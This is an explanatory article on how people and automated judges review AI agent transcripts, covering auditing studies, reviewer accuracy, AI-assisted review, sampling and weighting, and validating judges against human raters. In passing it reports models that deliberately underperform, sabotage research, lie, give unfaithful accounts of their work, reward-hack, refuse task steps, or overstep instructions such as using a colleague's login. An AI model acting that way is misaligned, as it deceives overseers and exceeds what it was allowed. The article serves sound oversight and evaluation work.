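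Human and AI reviewers both misread evidence they could plainly see. One of the harmless models was essentially a copy of a weaker model that the auditors had as an honest reference. The auditors expected it to be more capable, so they found it suspicious when, for example, it repeated commands that had already failed. An AI tool reviewing another harmless model took that model's accuracy of 49.9% as a sign that it was aiming for 50% to look neither weak nor strong.

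In phase two, the auditors trained models on a single correct answer and looked for unusually large jumps in score. This raised their estimate that Cedar was underperforming to 96%. They still suspected two harmless models, and their confidence about the other underperforming model fell from 93% to 49%, partly because they ran out of time to train it on the task where it was underperforming. The percentages may overstate what they believed, because the rules required at least 90% on an underperforming model to win. Transcript reading had worked better in an earlier trial with simpler models, where the auditors used it to catch one of two underperforming models and suspected none of the harmless ones. The two games involved ten models and one team of auditors, which is too few to estimate a detection rate.

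Shenoy and colleagues gave their auditors nearly everything a reviewer could ask for. A human expert worked on ten research questions and produced ten honest projects and twelve sabotaged ones, and 25 auditors completed 104 audits. When a random audit of a sabotaged project was paired with a random audit of an honest one, the sabotaged project was rated more suspicious 59% of the time (95% interval 37% to 77%), compared with 50% for guessing. The hit and false alarm rates in the table correspond to a d′ of about 0.5, far below the 1.9 of raters A and B in the earlier example. Flagging on weaker suspicion would have caught 82% of the sabotage but also flagged 73% of the honest work.

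The auditors did no better at explaining what was wrong. In 155 opportunities to identify a specific act of sabotage, they diagnosed it fully 27 times (17%) and partly another 14 times. Honest research also contains mistakes, dead ends and questionable choices, so finding a flaw doesn't prove sabotage, and more log entries would not have solved this problem. The result may not carry over directly to AI agents, because one person did all the sabotage and knew the honest results beforehand.

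Deeper access to a model can also fail to improve detection. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits with small neural networks as the auditors. Access to one layer of a language model's internal activity was crucial for detecting its lies, but access to more layers didn't always help when the lies were of an unfamiliar kind. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of tools for reading a model's internals was too long and noisy for AI investigators to use directly. Tools that questioned the model without reading its internals worked best overall. A team that negotiates for more access should therefore plan for the work of making it usable.

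### Training, shorter units and second readers

Reviewers who overlook evidence need to read differently. Training with feedback is an obvious thing to try, since raters otherwise seldom learn whether they were right. Shenoy and colleagues told their auditors the truth after every audit and described any sabotage, and the overall results were still poor. But this is a weak test of feedback, because the auditors averaged only about four audits each and all of them got feedback, so there was no comparison group. A better test would give half the raters the answers to a set of planted cases, then compare both halves on new cases.

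Shorter units can reduce skimming, but splitting a transcript can hide evidence that reviewers need. If one reviewer got entries 1 to 3 of the booking session and another got entries 4 to 6, neither could tell whether the other's entries included a full test run. It is safer to give each reviewer one claim to check against the whole log, which shortens the task and keeps the order of events visible.

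A checklist can keep reviewers from skipping steps. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) includes a short one for checking an agent's claim that it verified something: find the tool call that would support the claim, confirm that it returned relevant data, check that the data supports the claim, and count the sources the agent consulted. It was written for an automated judge, but a person could follow it just as well. Tired reviewers may tick the boxes without looking, so each tick should include a log entry number.

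Few studies appear to have directly tested whether checklists, shorter units or rotation help people who read AI transcripts. The nearest evidence concerns how software displays an agent's actions. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long list of an agent's steps. A new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, so they would probably have said it helped, but their accuracy hardly changed.

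Giving reviewers more time may not help much. In Shenoy and colleagues' study, the auditors' ability to separate sabotaged from honest projects rose from 51% after 30 minutes to 59% after 90, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true change could have been zero or negative.

There is better evidence for adding a second reader, because different auditors often found different flaws. With half credit for partial answers, a single audit scored 22% on average, the best answers from two audits combined scored 34%, and the best answers from all of a project's audits scored 47%. Finding one flaw didn't lead the auditors to the others, however. In one project, all five auditors at least partly identified one major act of sabotage, but none of them noticed the other two major ones.

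These gains depend on someone being able to pick out the correct diagnoses. Each auditor submitted five, so five auditors would submit 25, most of them wrong. Moving readers between tasks might keep them alert, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. If a team changes readers anyway, the new reader should start from the log rather than the previous reader's notes.

### Help from AI tools

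In the best-known early test of AI assistance for reviewers, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to point out errors in code that ChatGPT had written (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert bugs so that the errors would be known. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors reviewing the code, even though the contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each example.

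Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. Their reviews also contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints, though fewer than CriticGPT produced by itself. The contractors often deleted its comments, but the extra false alarms suggest that they kept some of its mistakes. They seldom added comments of their own, so problems that an assistant misses can be left out of the review. The code in this test was short, whereas an agent's session may involve many files.

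Later studies looked more closely at what happens when the assistant is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with several forms of help. The table shows their accuracy on cases where the AI's confidence was low.

| | AI's judgement was right | AI's judgement was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Evidence and search results only | 79.3% | 64.0% |

Showing people only the evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Other kinds of assistance helped more when the AI was right but led people to adopt its mistakes when it was wrong, and overall accuracy didn't improve. This suggests that a transcript review tool should point reviewers to the relevant log entries and hide its verdict, at least until they have recorded their own.

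*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. One form of help, apparently a display of the AI's two leading answers, raised people's accuracy from 44% to 61% when the AI was right but didn't change it significantly when the AI was wrong. Both studies report only accuracy, so they don't show whether the help reduced misses or false alarms.

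*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) provides a more practical example, from lawyers' work. It tested people who review cases in which one party never responded to the court. Unaided reviewers did worse than the AI on every requirement they had to check, and reviewers working with the AI generally did better than either. Aided reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. They adopted some on points that unaided reviewers had got right, but the AI's correct advice helped more than these mistakes hurt.

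Reviewers can also miss or dismiss an AI assistant's correct findings. Shenoy and colleagues gave every auditor two reports by Claude Opus 4.8 on the project. The reports contained a full diagnosis of one act of sabotage, yet no auditor identified any part of it. The auditors may have missed the diagnosis or dismissed it as another false alarm. Because every auditor had the reports, the study can't show whether the reports helped or hurt their performance.

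Most tools for reviewing transcripts search for suspicious passages and leave the decision to a person. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent flags possible failures and the auditor confirms or dismisses each one. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Docent, a widely used transcript analysis tool, has helped researchers find unsolvable problems in a benchmark and models that ignored instructions. Taylor and colleagues' auditors also used Docent, and their automated tools often made harmless models look suspicious.

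FaithDetector, a tool from Yang and colleagues, checks the claims in an agent's report against the record. About 91% of its flags were correct, and it caught 87% of the unfaithful claims. The figures for the same underlying model with a one-line request were 79% and 60%. All these figures measure agreement with labels from the team that designed the detector, so the detector may do less well by other people's standards. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers make better decisions with it.

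Automated searches also miss relevant behavior. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes researchers who read low-scoring transcripts from a cybersecurity test by hand. In several, the agent had refused to carry out key steps, sometimes without using any of the obvious keywords, so a simple text search would have missed those refusals. This is one reason for reviewers to keep reading some transcripts that no tool has flagged.

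### Dividing reviewer hours

Flagged sessions are the best place to find incidents, but measuring how often incidents occur requires random samples. CriticGPT, for example, reviewed ChatGPT answers that a first contractor had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, people who checked agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critique gave such low ratings only 6% of the time. Some of this gap may have come from the critiques persuading people, but problems do seem to have been much more common in the flagged answers.

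Suppose a team has 10,000 sessions and a tool has flagged 400 of them. A quarter of the flagged sessions contain an incident, and so do 1% of the other 9,600, though the team doesn't know this yet. It has 80 hours and needs half an hour per session, so it can read 160. It should pick sessions at random within each group and weight the results by the size of the group:

estimated rate = 0.04 × (share of flagged sample with an incident) + 0.96 × (share of unflagged sample with an incident)

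With the true shares, this is 0.04 × 0.25 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0196, or about 2%. The next table shows the expected results of different ways of dividing the team's 160 readings, assuming reviewers recognise every incident they read.

| Flagged sessions read | Unflagged sessions read | Incidents found, on average | Standard error of the estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 0 | 40 | No estimate possible |
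| 120 | 40 | 30 | 1.5 percentage points |
| 80 | 80 | 21 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 24 | 136 | 7 | 0.9 percentage points |

The last row gives the most precise estimate possible with 160 readings, but it is barely more precise than an even split and finds only a third as many incidents. An even split is a sensible place to start in this example. A team that already has a good estimate of the rate can spend more of its hours on the flagged sessions, and a team about to publish a rate should spend fewer on them.

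Even with an equal split, the estimate is rough. There is a 45% chance that the 80 unflagged sessions will contain no incidents, in which case the team would estimate a rate of about 1%, half the true figure. The team should publish the interval along with the estimate. Any incident found in the unflagged sample is especially useful because it shows the team what its tool misses.

The team should decide in advance how many unflagged sessions to review and protect the time set aside for them. A confirmed incident always seems more urgent than an ordinary transcript, and investigating one can easily use up that time. Yang and colleagues make a similar case for routine checks, since the problems they studied in detail were discovered only because a user challenged the agent. Reviewers also shouldn't know whether a session was flagged, or they will read the unflagged ones less carefully.

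The team can read every session with a flag too serious to leave to random sampling, and sample from the remaining flagged sessions, as long as it treats the serious ones as a third group with its own weight. It can't combine everything it has read and report the share with an incident. With an even split, that would be 21 out of 160, or 13%, more than six times the true rate.

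## Using human ratings to check automated judges

To find out how far to trust an automated judge, researchers usually have it label every transcript, have people label a sample, and report how often the two agree. The agreement rate depends on how the researchers chose the sample, what the people knew, how many people labeled it, and whose label counted when labels differed.

### Choosing the sample

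A random sample represents all the transcripts, but if the judge flags 2% of them, a sample of 100 will include only about two flagged ones. Most teams therefore enrich the sample by including more of the flagged transcripts.

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, tested whether three current models would overstep their instructions. An AI auditor played the user and continued real coding sessions. Lim and Neo wrote a judge for each of three scenarios, including one that decided whether the model had used a colleague's login details. A person checked each judge by reading ten audits: four that the judge had flagged, three that it had passed and three borderline cases.

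This design can reveal a badly broken judge with only 30 audits, but it provides very little information about misses. If a person reads three random audits that the judge passed and agrees with all three, the judge could still be wrong about as many as 63% of the audits it passed (the upper limit of a 95% interval). Lim and Neo report a sensitivity of 100% for all three judges, but warn that ten audits per judge are too few to put a tight limit on the errors.

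Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 conversations for users abusing AI models. Word patterns and a moderation classifier flagged messages, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether samples of those flags were right, and one of the researchers checked 107 of its judgements. The researcher took the top rows of each sample rather than a random selection. The rows for word patterns were sorted by category, so the researcher checked only profanity among those flags. Nobody checked the judge on jailbreaks or sexual coercion, the two most common categories after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

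In another part of the audit, the author and the judge agreed on all 22 messages. Five of the 22 (23%) were attacks on the assistant, compared with 8% in the full sample, and a statistical test suggested that the difference was not due to chance. Extra true cases are acceptable if researchers can correct for them. Lim and Neo could do so because they included the extra cases on purpose and knew how likely each audit was to be chosen. Zeng and colleagues had no such probabilities for rows that happened to be at the top of a file.

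The author also read 29 messages neither detector flagged and found mistreatment in four of them (14%). About 95% of all messages were unflagged, so if those 29 were typical, the detectors would have missed mistreatment in about 13% of all messages. The paper's main estimate, which corrects for false alarms but not for misses, is 0.9%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the main estimate covers only mistreatment aimed at the assistant, while the four missed cases were solicitation and roleplay prompts. The 29 messages also came from one small part of the dataset. Even so, the misses could easily matter more than all the false alarms the researchers corrected for.

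### Weighting an enriched sample

Suppose a judge labels 5,000 transcripts and flags 250. A person reads 50 of the flagged transcripts and 50 of the other 4,750, without seeing the judge's labels.

| | Person finds the behaviour | Person doesn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 40 | 10 |
| Judge doesn't flag | 1 | 49 |

To weight a sample back to the full set, divide the size of each group by the number of transcripts read from it. Each flagged transcript in the sample stands for 250 / 50 = 5 transcripts, and each unflagged one stands for 4,750 / 50 = 95. Multiplying the counts by these weights gives an estimate for all 5,000:

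| | Person would find the behaviour | Person wouldn't find it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 200 | 50 |
| Judge doesn't flag | 95 | 4,655 |

The weighting changes most of the results:

| Measure | In the sample | Weighted to all transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that the person confirms (precision) | 80% | 80% |
| Cases the person finds that the judge flagged (sensitivity) | 98% | 68% |
| Transcripts with the behaviour | 41% | 5.9% |
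| Agreement | 89% | 97% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Precision stays the same because all the flagged transcripts have the same weight. Sensitivity drops by 30 percentage points because the one missed case the person found represents 95 missed cases. If the person had found none, the sensitivity estimate would have been 100%, and with two it would have been 51%. Reading more unflagged transcripts makes the estimate steadier. If the judge gives suspicion scores, the team can also put unflagged transcripts with middling scores in a separate group and read more of them, since most misses are likely to be there.

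*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) used the same kind of weighting to correct its results. It compared a new method of getting models to describe their own hidden behaviours with an older one. The researchers knew what each behaviour was, and a judge decided whether each response described it. Raters then labelled a sample of the responses.

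One model had learned to answer questions with the names of former German cities and, as a side effect, had started to bring up German nationalism. The judge accepted 3% of its self-reports under the new method and 9% under the old one. After correction, the figures were 40% and 15%, which reversed the order of the two methods. Nearly all of that 40% comes from responses the judge had rejected, and the raters had read only seven of those roughly 485 responses. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the new method was better, though it is a good reason to read more responses.

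The correction did not change the ranking of the two methods for the other six behaviours, but it changed some of the numbers a lot. For a model trained to give false answers, the judge had counted 420 of 500 responses as describing its dishonesty in general terms. The number estimated from the raters' labels is 110 to 150. The old method invented behaviours twice as often as the new one according to the judge, but only 1.3 to 1.7 times as often when estimated from the raters' labels. A judge can therefore be good enough to show which method is better but not by how much, so a team should check the particular claim it wants to publish.

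### Choosing and blinding raters

People who see the judge's verdict tend to adopt some of its mistakes, as they do with other AI assistance, so their agreement with the judge will be too high. The raters in all three studies labelled transcripts without seeing the verdict. Kutsyk and Zieliński also hid which method had produced each response, and Lim and Neo hid the name of the model and whether it had been given an explicit rule. A team that shows people the verdict to clear false alarms quickly can still use those people's corrections, but shouldn't report their agreement with the judge as an independent check.

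Kutsyk and Zieliński had six raters: the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two AI models. Blinding can't remove what an author already knows about a study. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the judge and each rater on two questions.

| Rater | Does the response describe the real behaviour? | Did the model invent a behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| First author | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Volunteers (majority) | 0.31 | 0.11 |
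| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| All six (majority) | 0.53 | 0.38 |

If the first author had been the only rater, the paper would have reported 0.61 on the first question, twice the figure for the volunteers. The author may have understood the behaviours better, or may have shared assumptions that went into the judge's instructions. The volunteers also labelled only some of the responses, so the two figures don't cover quite the same cases. Using several raters shows that the results depend on who is rating, but not which explanation is right. Lim and Neo used only one rater, as did Zeng and colleagues, so we can't tell whether theirs do.

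### Settling disputes with the judge

In two of the three scenarios, Lim and Neo's annotator agreed with the judge on every audit the annotator could decide. All three disagreements came from the other scenario, where the user only asked questions and the judge checked whether the model edited files anyway. In each case, the model had edited a comment, a text document or a file of notes, and the annotator didn't count the edit because it left the program's behaviour unchanged. The rubric counted any edit to a file, so Lim and Neo concluded that the annotator had misread it and kept the judge's labels.

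They read the rubric correctly. But a reader who sees that Kimi K3 overstepped in 31 of 100 audits may well assume that it changed working code. On the annotator's reading of the rubric, only 55% of this judge's flags were correct (weighted to the full set). If that share applied equally to every model, Kimi K3's count would be about 17. The annotator's mistake shows that the rubric is broader than a careful person expected, so it would make sense to report code edits separately.

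Checking only the disagreements also makes the judge look better than it is. A second look can show that the judge was right and the annotator was wrong, as it did here, but it can't reveal cases where they agreed on a wrong answer. The team should therefore review some of the agreements too. For this judge, the team should report the original agreement of seven out of ten, along with the explanation for the other three.

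In two of the ten audits for another judge, the annotator couldn't tell from the transcript whether the behaviour had occurred. Lim and Neo excluded these two from the agreement score and found perfect agreement on the other eight. Excluding such cases is reasonable if the exclusions are reported, as these were, but the score then won't show whether a judge gives firm verdicts without enough evidence.

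### When people disagree with each other

A perfect judge can get a mediocre kappa if its human raters make mistakes. In the earlier example, two people who are each right 85% of the time, with independent errors and two equally common labels, have a kappa of 0.49 with each other. A judge that is always right agrees with each person 85% of the time, which gives a kappa of only 0.70. Under these assumptions, a perfect judge's expected kappa with one rater is the square root of the raters' kappa with each other.

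This helps interpret Kutsyk and Zieliński's results on invented behaviours. Fleiss' kappa among the raters was 0.45, so a perfect judge should reach about 0.67 with any one rater and more with the majority, which is usually more accurate. The judge reached only 0.38 with the majority, so rater errors are unlikely to explain all of its disagreement with them. The comparison is rough because the 0.45 covers only responses that at least three raters labelled, and two of the six raters were AI models.

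The author and the two AI raters also agreed more with one another (0.64 to 0.66) on whether responses described the real behaviour than any of them did with the judge. Kutsyk and Zieliński conclude that the judge's errors were systematic. That is the most likely explanation, but raters can make systematic errors too. A judge that read the logs perfectly would have a kappa of zero with the five raters who went by tone, and retraining it to match them would make it less accurate.

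Agreement between AI models has the same limits. In *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026), one AI model built test scenarios for another, and three judge models scored the results for reward hacking, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. Krippendorff's alpha among the judges was between 0.63 and 0.75. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the results very similarly, while MiniMax M2.5 agreed less with both. MiniMax may have been the weakest judge, or it may have detected problems that the other two missed. The study didn't collect human ratings, and Slater and colleagues suggest comparing the judges with people in future work.

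The choice of rubric also affected their results, even with the same three judges. When the judges scored sessions from 1 to 10, giving the scenario-building model an existing codebase clearly reduced reward hacking in three of four pairs of models. When they scored the same sessions with another team's yes-or-no rubric, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Slater and colleagues think this is because a yes-or-no answer is less sensitive. Agreement among the judges wouldn't show which rubric better captures what the models did.

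### The alternative annotator test

A fixed target such as a kappa of 0.6 ignores how well people agree on the same task. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, instead ask whether the judge represents a group of people about as well as one of its own members does. The test needs at least three people who have labelled the same sample, and for category labels it works as follows:

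1. Set one person aside. For each transcript, calculate the share of the remaining people who chose the same label as the judge, and the share who chose the same label as the person set aside.
2. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as the person's, and give the person a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. In a tie, both get a point.
3. Calculate the share of transcripts on which each of them got a point.
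4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, written ε. The allowance reflects the fact that a judge is cheaper and faster, so a team may accept slightly worse labels.
5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests.
6. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people.

Suppose three people and an automated judge label 100 transcripts, and we compare the judge with one of the people, rater A, by how well each matches the other two. The judge matches them better on 8 transcripts, A does on 12, and they tie on 80. Ties count for both, so the judge scores 88% and A scores 92%. With an allowance of 0.10, the test requires evidence that the judge's true score is above 82%. Its observed score is higher, but a result this good would happen about 9% of the time if its true score were exactly 82%, so the judge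 doesn't succeed against A at the usual 5% level. With an allowance of 0.15, the probability falls below 1% and the judge succeeds (before the correction for several tests). A team should therefore choose the allowance before it sees the results.

The test is more useful than a kappa target when several labels are defensible, because it compares the judge with the range of human opinion. It assumes that the annotators are the right people to imitate and that the sampled transcripts resemble those the judge will label later. Neither Lim and Neo nor Zeng and colleagues could have used it, because each study had only one annotator.

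It also treats agreement with people as the goal. With the five raters who went by tone, a judge that read the logs correctly would fail, because it would get points on only half the transcripts while each person got points on all of them. A judge that went by tone would pass. If the people all label at random, a judge that does the same matches the group as well as any of them, and with enough transcripts it will usually pass.

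### When ground truth should replace human consensus

Human ratings are unnecessary when a record can settle what happened. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles in which they had to combine four numbers to reach a target. Software can check the arithmetic exactly, so the researchers didn't need raters to identify the failed attempts. They still had to judge whether each response admitted the failure, which the arithmetic check couldn't determine because it depends on the response's meaning. In eight training runs of one model, an automatic detector found admissions in between 6% and 63% of failures, while an estimate based on blind reading gave a range of 17% to 100%.

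Teams can often split a label into facts that a script can check and judgments that people need to make. In Lim and Neo's third scenario, a script could list every file the model edited, and people would only need to decide which edits matter. If people and a trustworthy log disagree about a fact like this, the team should correct the human label before using it to score a judge.

Human consensus is a better standard when the label depends on how people would react, such as whether a summary would mislead a reasonable user. Logs can't settle that question. The team should choose raters who resemble the users, and the judge's score then measures how well it predicts the raters' opinions. For hidden motives, the team has to use planted cases, because people and logs may both fail to reveal the motive.

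Independent evidence is often impractical to gather for every transcript, but gathering it for a subset can show whether to trust the judge or the raters when they disagree. Suppose a team establishes the facts for 200 sessions and finds that the judge is right about 95% of them and the raters about 80%. If their errors are independent, the judge and a rater will agree on only about 77%. A team that saw only the agreement rate might adjust the judge to match the raters, even though the raters are wrong four times as often.
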